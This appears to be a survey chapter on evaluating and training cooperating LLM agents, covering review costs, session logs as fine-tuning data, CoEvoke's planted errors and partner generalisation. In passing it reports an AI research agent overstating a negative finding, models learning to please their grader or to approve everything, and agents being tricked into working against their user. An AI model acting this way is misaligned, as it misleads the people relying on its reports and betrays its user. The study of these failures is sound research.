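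Even fairly good agreement on labels can leave the size of an effect in doubt. *The Collaboration Gap* estimates how much of the link between grounding and success is mediated by planning several moves ahead. Different models' grounding scores correlated at 0.71 to 0.79, but repeating the analysis with Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels lowered the estimate from about 0.12 to about 0.04. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but the two 95% intervals didn't overlap.

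### Judging work that tests cannot judge

A test can show whether `groupby` sorts in the right order, but not whether a paper answers its research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used human reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, the other about detecting when data in tables has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions best, then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

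The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers, with code to reproduce the results. The authors rejected both, giving one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1. In the paper on tabular data, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, so an audit for cheating would have missed the problem.

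Model reviewers noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human reviewers. The agents' own review tool did not recommend acceptance in any round and, like the human reviewers, criticised the hand-picked data. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts. As the researchers point out, two bad papers aren't enough to tell whether the stricter reviewer recognises quality or rejects everything. Giving it the two original papers as well would have been a useful check.

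The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have judged the papers more harshly. Blind review would remove that bias but add noise. NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two separate committees, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. Scores this low from reviewers confident in their judgment are unlikely to be due to chance, but they cover only two papers.

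This study had no paired condition. Researchers comparing solo and paired work should give the same expert the solo paper and the paired paper in random order, without the agents' messages or anything else that shows how many agents wrote each one. Before the expert reads them, software should check whatever it can, including page count, since both of the agents' papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine.

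### What a reviewer's time costs

Expert review took days, which is one reason Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The agent working on tabular data spent about $1,230 of its $3,000 budget on model calls. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, two eight-hour days of review would cost $1,600, more than those calls. A comparison of solo and paired runs that counts only compute can therefore leave out the larger part of the cost.

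If a person reviews every result and the rejected ones are worthless, the cost of one accepted result is

(cost of model calls + cost of review) / share of results accepted.

The next table applies this to a coding task. The acceptance rates for the solo agent and the pair (the lead and member) come from CooperBench's rerun. The other numbers are invented, and the hypothetical reviewer earns $90 an hour and makes no mistakes.

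| Set-up | Model calls | Review | Accepted | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | $1.00 | 20 min, $30.00 | 56% | $55 |
| Pair, as easy to review | $2.00 | 20 min, $30.00 | 61% | $52 |
| Pair, slower to review | $2.00 | 25 min, $37.50 | 61% | $65 |
| Solo, with a second run if the reviewer rejects the first | $1.44 | 29 min, $43.20 | 71% | $63 |

The pair uses twice as much compute but is still slightly cheaper per accepted result, because each rejected result wastes $30 of someone's time. That saving disappears if the pair's code takes just over a minute longer to review, which could easily happen if the reviewer has to follow two styles of code and the merge between them. Review could also be faster if the lead agent has already tidied up the member's work. CooperBench scores results with tests, so it can't show which is more common.

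The last row assumes two solo runs would have different outcomes on 30% of tasks. Adding a second run completes more tasks, but each accepted result costs more than with a single run because the reviewer often reads two results. An automatic selector that chose well enough would save some of that reading.

Reviewers can also run out of time. Someone with six hours a day for review can read 18 results at 20 minutes each. If agents used to deliver 15 a day and now deliver 30, 12 go unread each day, and the backlog reaches 60 after a five-day week. The reviewer could keep up by spending 12 minutes on each result, but would probably miss more mistakes. When review is the bottleneck, the useful measure is accepted results per hour of review. The solo agent in the table yields 3 × 0.56 = 1.7, while the pair that is slower to review yields 2.4 × 0.61 = 1.5, so the solo agent does better on this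 measure even if the pair finishes its code sooner.

### Comparing agents with human pairs

In January 2026, Khatua and colleagues wrote that the agents' losses contrast sharply with human teams, where extra members typically raise productivity. They were describing human teams in general and had not measured any on CooperBench's tasks. The later conference version added the small test described earlier, in which human pairs solved 9 of 10 tasks and agents solved 3 of 10.

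Ten tasks are barely enough to show a difference that large. Assuming both sides attempted the same ten, if the agents also failed the one task that the humans failed, all six discordant tasks favoured the humans, and McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.03. If the agents solved that task, the discordant tasks split seven to one in the humans' favour, and p = 0.07.

The test also doesn't include people working alone, and a human baseline for coordination needs both solo and paired scores for people and agents. Suppose people solve 95% of the tasks alone and 90% in pairs, while agents solve 56% alone and 51% in pairs. Human pairs would solve far more tasks than agent pairs, but both groups would score 5 points lower in pairs than alone.

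Collecting human results takes a lot of working time. If a feature takes a programmer an hour, a task with two features takes two hours, whether one person does both or two people do one each. Running both conditions therefore takes four hours per task, so the 249 tasks calculated earlier for detecting a 10-point difference would take about 1,000 hours. People also remember what they have done, so the same person can't attempt a task in a pair and then alone, as a fresh copy of an agent can. The usual solution is to split the participants into two groups. One group does half of the tasks alone and the rest in pairs, and the other group does the reverse.

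The human pairs would need to work under the same conditions as the agents, with separate copies of the code, text messages only and a final merge. It would also matter whether the partners already knew each other, since colleagues share habits.

Starting with mazes would make a human baseline quicker to collect, because they take minutes rather than hours. *The Collaboration Gap* has no human pairs. The original papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues set a standard of quality, but they can't replace a human baseline because they took months of work, while the agents had six days.

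## Logged cooperative sessions as training data

Researchers keep logs of cooperative sessions mainly to find out why agents fail, but they can also use them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on further examples. A model fine-tuned on these logs might learn to ask better questions or catch a partner's mistake, but it might also learn to approve everything if the logged agents did so.

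### What a usable log contains

A simplified log of the failed Jinja run from CooperBench would contain four events.

| Order | Event | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent B writes both parameters into its own file, with the default set to True | B |
| 2 | B reports the default in a message | A and B |
| 3 | A, whose description gives False as the default, carries on without objecting | A |
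| 4 | Software merges the two files, and a test fails | Neither agent |

A researcher can turn A's decision at step 3 into a training example by giving the model everything A had seen by then and specifying what it should do next, which here is to point out the mistake. The input must not include B's file or the test result, because they would make the decision easy and the model would learn to rely on information it won't have in a real run. The log therefore has to record who saw what and in which order. It also has to record later revisions and the final result, because without them nobody could tell that A should have spoken up.

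CooperBench's *Output structure* documents one format for logging cooperative sessions. Each agent has its own file of prompts, responses and tool results, all with timestamps. Other files hold each agent's changes, the messages between the agents, the outcome of the merge and the test results for each feature. The message file records when an agent sent each message, but the time the partner received it appears only in the partner's own file.

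CooperBench has released the trajectories of all six runs from its May 2026 rerun with GPT-5.5. Those from the Codex harness don't record when each step happened, so the team estimated the agents' working times from log file timestamps, to within a few seconds. When both agents acted at nearly the same moment, it may be impossible to tell what one knew of the other's work.

*CoEvoke* uses a stricter format that links each criticism to the revision that followed and labels every event with who could see it. But in software tasks, reviewers may have seen a summary of test results that the published logs leave out. If so, a reviewer that approved a patch because the tests had passed would appear to have approved it just from reading the code.

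### How one log becomes many examples

A conversation with 20 turns can yield 20 training examples, one per turn. The input is everything the speaker had seen so far, and the output is the turn itself. Each input repeats most of the one before, so a model learns much less from these examples than from 20 taken from separate conversations. Long sessions would also dominate training, which *CoEvoke* prevents by giving every task the same total weight. If one task yields 2 decisions and another yields 20, each decision in the longer one counts a tenth as much.

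Two CooperBench agents may pass a task even though one of them ignored a question, and a failed run may contain an excellent plan. Researchers therefore must decide which parts of a log count as good, and the main training methods differ in how they decide.

#### Imitating successful sessions

The simplest method is to select good sessions and train a model to reproduce them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *SOTOPIA-π* with role-played social situations, such as persuading a friend to join a trip. In each round of training, GPT-4 invented 100 situations, and models played each one with ten pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated from 0 to 10 how well each character had achieved its goal. The researchers trained the small model Mistral-7B on highly rated turns, first from conversations between two copies of GPT-4 and then from its own conversations.

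On 14 hard situations, GPT-4 rated the small trained model almost as high as a GPT-4 agent (5.71 and 5.89), but human raters found a larger gap (4.29 and 5.25). Compared with the human ratings, GPT-4 overrated the trained model by 1.42 points and the GPT-4 agent by only 0.64. GPT-4 had both chosen the training examples and graded the result, so the trained model had probably learned in part to write what GPT-4 rates highly. Using tests or human ratings for the final evaluation avoids this problem.

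The selection rule also determines what kind of cooperation a model learns. *You Only Align Once* (2026) collected reasoning by the model Kimi-K2 from 10,000 simulated games against nine kinds of opponent. It kept cases where the agent cooperated whatever the opponent did and justified this by the common good, and it excluded reasoning about retaliation. A model trained on these examples may be a pleasant partner, but it could also be easy to exploit, since in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defection is unprofitable only because the other player might retaliate.

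#### Reinforcement learning on joint outcomes

In reinforcement learning, agents attempt a task and training strengthens whatever actions led to good results, so nobody has to supply examples of good behaviour. With two agents, it is hard to tell which one was responsible for a good result.

*CoRe-Code* (Dou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) solves this by training one agent at a time. A planner writes several plans for a programming problem, and a coder writes several programs from each. A plan gets a higher reward if its programs pass more tests, with a further reward for programs that should run fast. Only the planner changes at this stage, so if one plan's programs pass 90% of the tests and another's pass 30%, the difference can't come from a change in the coder, though it can still come from luck. The researchers then train the coder to work from the improved planner's plans.

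Stored logs are less useful for this method because they show how the coder responded to plans that the improved planner might no longer write. Dou and colleagues therefore generate new sessions during training.

They also measure how much the planner helps, with a quantity called collaboration gain:

CG = 1 − (coder's pass rate alone) / (coder's pass rate with the planner).

If the coder passes 30% of tests alone and 40% with a plan, the gain is 1 − 30/40 = 25%. This gain rose during the planner's training with all three models tested. The coder was frozen at this stage, so the gain can't have risen because the coder got worse at working alone. But a better plan may contain more of the solution, so it would be useful to know how well the trained planner could write the programs by itself.

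*MALT* (2024) divides credit among three roles. A generator answers a question, a verifier criticises the answer and a refiner writes the final version. With three attempts at every stage, one question produces a tree of 3 answers, 9 criticisms and 27 final versions. Software marks the final versions as right or wrong and passes these results back up the tree, so a criticism that usually leads to right answers counts as good. Each role then trains on its own good and bad examples. Unlike a single log, the tree shows what would have happened if an agent had responded differently.

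#### Distilling a team into one model

Cooperative logs can also be used to train a single model to do some of a team's work alone. *AgentArk* (2026) does this by training a model on the reasoning of several agents. Its best results came from methods that use a second model to score individual reasoning steps. Running one model costs less than running several.

This kind of training is meant to raise the solo score, so it could widen the coordination gap even when it works as intended. The distilled models that did so badly in the maze experiment were trained differently, to imitate one larger model.

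### CoEvoke: planting errors to obtain corrections

A fourth method trains only the agent that checks the work and leaves the agents that do the work unchanged. *CoEvoke*, published in October 2026 by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and China Unicom, is the most detailed example. Its checkers include judges, which accept an answer or send it back for repair, and verifiers, which accept or reject a patch.

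Ordinary sessions are poor training data for a checker. Capable agents often get a task right the first time, so the checker approves at once and the log contains no correction. Teams that fail may repeat the same search or revision without getting any closer. Only 7 of 891 decisions from ordinary sessions called for a repair. At that rate, the researchers would have needed about 56,000 decisions to collect the 440 calls for repair they eventually used. A checker that approved everything would have matched more than 99% of the 891 decisions.

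They got them by making something go wrong at the start of a session, in one of three ways.

| Planted difficulty | How it works |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Software changes a number, a true-or-false label or a table entry in a correct first answer and confirms that the result is wrong |
| Missing fact | One agent in a debate doesn't see a fact that it needs for a proof, but the others do |
| Weak start | A small model writes the first answer, and a stronger one takes over if the checker asks for a repair |

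The researchers ran each of 1,197 tasks with and without one of the first two planted difficulties. Adding the difficulty raised the number of runs in which the checker gave feedback from 4 (0.33%) to 1,194 (99.75%). All the runs still ended with a correct answer, so the agents could recover from the difficulties. In 732 of the altered runs, the final answer was a corrected version of an earlier one. In some of the others, the team may have chosen a correct answer from a different agent. In another 1,090 tasks, starting with a weak model raised the share of runs with feedback from 5% to 70%.

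These percentages measure how much correction the logs contain, not how well agents find errors. When the researchers collected sessions for training, the checkers had help from reference solutions, which they won't have in real use. The planted errors may also be unusually easy to spot. If software changes only the final number, a judge just has to notice that it doesn't match the calculation. The weak model's mistakes are probably closer to what a checker will see in practice.

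The researchers also tested whether a team does better when an adviser gives hints based on a reference solution. With five models each attempting 80 software tasks, the number of successful runs rose from 348 to 361 out of 400. This is a small gain given the adviser's access to the solution, though the rules forbade the adviser from revealing it.

The published dataset has 4,567 trajectories on 4,130 tasks. Of the trajectories, 1,763 are software repairs, 1,392 are logic problems, 923 are mathematics problems and 489 are constraint puzzles. About 95% ended in success, and 202 of the 208 failures were in software. A model trained only to predict whether a session succeeds would therefore learn little from the mathematics and puzzle sessions, so the dataset is valuable mainly for the decisions agents made during the sessions.

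#### What the checkers learned

To test whether sessions with planted errors make better training data than ordinary sessions, the researchers trained two copies of a judge based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B, one on each kind of session. Both trained on 891 decisions from the same 884 tasks. In the sessions with planted errors, 49% of the decisions called for a repair. Each judge then worked in a team on ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 planning problems not used in training.

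The team succeeded on 35.4% of the problems with the first judge and 42.1% with the second. Neither session had planted errors at this stage, so what the second judge learned also applies to ordinary mistakes. The difference of 6.7 points is about three times its standard error, even without matching the tasks. But the researchers trained each judge only once, and another random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, might have produced a larger or smaller difference. Part of the difference may also come from the ordinary sessions making the first judge worse, because they gave it almost nothing but approvals to copy.

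The verifiers worked on SWE-bench Verified, again in teams whose other members stayed the same.

| Checker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier that sees the issue and the patch | 24.8% | 32.4% |
| Verifier that also sees part of the earlier session | 23.4% | 32.8% |
| Reviewer that can read files and run public tests | 53.2% | Not trained |

Training the two verifiers added 7.6 and 9.4 points, but an untrained reviewer with tools did far better than either. This agrees with the evidence on self-audit, where new information helped more than another careful reading. Training might also help a reviewer with tools, and that would be the most useful combination to test next. After training, showing the verifier part of the session produced only two more successes in 500 tasks.

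The solving agents were not trained, so these results don't show that cooperative logs teach agents to divide work or share information better. Freezing the solvers does make the gains easier to interpret, because the gains can't come from better coding or mathematics. All the models that were trained or used in the final tests were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the teams were small too. With stronger models, the solver would make fewer mistakes for a judge to catch, and the judge might already know when to ask for a repair.

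### What OpenAI has said about its own training

OpenAI now trains at least some of its models alongside other agents. Its researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 interviews, summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, that the models sometimes train this way, have tools for messaging each other, and are encouraged to achieve objectives together.

Brown called this "a very difficult thing to train". Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He mainly attributed the later success to models becoming more general and powerful, without explaining what else had changed. He had already said in a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that the field relied too much on methods that need a lot of guidance and wouldn't scale.

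Brown's description fits reinforcement learning on joint outcomes, but it leaves out most of what a researcher would need to evaluate the method. He doesn't say what the tasks are, whether each agent earns its own reward or shares one with the group, whether the partners are copies of the same model, or whether OpenAI reuses the logged sessions. Most importantly, he gives no solo or paired scores from before and after the training. OpenAI's swarms have produced impressive results, but those results can't show what the multi-agent training contributed. Brown gave the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for the best-known result, on the Navier–Stokes problem.

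### Testing whether the training worked

#### Tasks the model hasn't seen

Keeping logs from evaluation tasks out of the training data isn't enough when tasks share features, as they do in CooperBench. If a researcher trains on logs from 36 of the 45 tasks in a Jinja pool and tests on the other 9, chosen at random, nearly every feature in the test will also appear in the training logs, often with working code. Each pool should therefore be used only for training or only for testing. Splitting by library is safer still, since two pools may come from the same library.

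Contamination can also make the coordination gap look smaller. If both agents have memorized a finished solution that contains both features, they need little communication. The pair's score may then rise more than the solo score, although the agents coordinate no better.

CooperBench's logs were online by the end of January 2026, so there is a real risk that developers will train later models on them. The format's evaluation file can hold the output of failed tests, including the value a test expected. Khatua and colleagues hid the tests from their agents, but a model trained on such a file could have seen part of them.

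The CooperBench team has also begun training its own models. It lists a public dataset of 792 rows for training a "cooperator", and the resulting model is *cooperator-qwen35-35b-a3b-sft*. The model's page includes neither scores nor the tasks the rows came from, so outsiders can't yet tell which CooperBench tasks would be a fair test of the model.

#### Partners the model hasn't met

Two agents that train together may develop habits that work only between them, as the Hanabi experiments showed. Even without joint training, a model can do well with a copy of itself and badly with other models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which.

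The first player can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second sees the animal. The first player can also switch a light on or off without losing points, but the players have no agreed code. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Removing the wall therefore guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the players use the light instead and happen to interpret it the same way half the time, they average 0.

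Gemini 3 Pro always switched the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with a copy of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini used the same code, but GPT-5.2 reasoned that a light naturally meant a dog. A test that paired Gemini only with itself would have missed this mismatch. When Hayler and colleagues gave different models the same written principles for coordinating with strangers, the models consistently chose the safe option.

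A test of cooperative training should therefore pair the trained model with partners from other model families, in both roles. Wang and colleagues did part of this. They trained Mistral-7B on conversations from GPT-4 and from Mistral-7B itself, then tested it with GPT-3.5, though testing with only one partner is still narrow.

Test partners can also be too similar to training partners. *CollabBench* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after cooperative training in two games. In one game, it used 40 scenarios for training and 10 for testing. It made the training partners by slightly changing the behaviour of 15 profiles from its test collection. No partner appears in both training and testing, but some may behave very similarly. In the other game, all five scenarios were part of the training, so a higher score there doesn't show that the model could handle a new scenario.

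Some of the test partners should be unhelpful or hostile. Understanding AI raises the question of whether other agents could trick a model trained to collaborate into working against its own user. A test with only well-meaning partners can't show whether this would happen, and would reward a model for trusting everyone.

#### Solo scores before and after

A smaller coordination gap can mean that pairs have improved or that the solo agent has become worse. The figures below are invented.

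| | Solo | Paired | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20 | 40% |
| After: only the pair improves | 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% |
| After: only the solo agent gets worse | 40% | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| After: both improve equally | 65% | 45% | 20 | 31% |
| After: only the solo agent improves | 60% | 30% | 30 | 50% |

The second and third rows have the same 10-point gap, and the relative gap falls in both, but the training helped only in the second. The pair scores highest in the fourth row, yet the gap in points hasn't changed. The last row shows what successful distillation might look like. Ranking the results by gap alone would put it last, although no score fell.

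Such losses do occur. Wang and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, a general knowledge test, before and after training. The original model scored 49.2%. It scored 43.5% after training only on its own highly rated conversations, but 48.6% after training first on GPT-4's conversations and then on its own. A general test can reveal such damage, but it can't replace solo runs on the tasks the pairs were given.

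The change in the gap is also harder to measure than either score, because it depends on four scores. If each score varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the SWE-bench experiments described earlier, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √4 = 3 points. An apparent improvement of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance.

Even a real improvement in pairs may not come from better cooperation. Fine-tuning on any coding sessions might teach a model to use its tools better, which would help it both alone and in pairs. To separate these effects, a researcher could train one copy of a model on cooperative logs and another on the same amount of solo logs from the same tasks. If the first copy improved more in pairs and both did equally well alone, the cooperative part of the logs would be the likely reason. CooperBench has published 368 solo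 entries and 368 paired entries from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same harness, which may be enough for a small version of this experiment.
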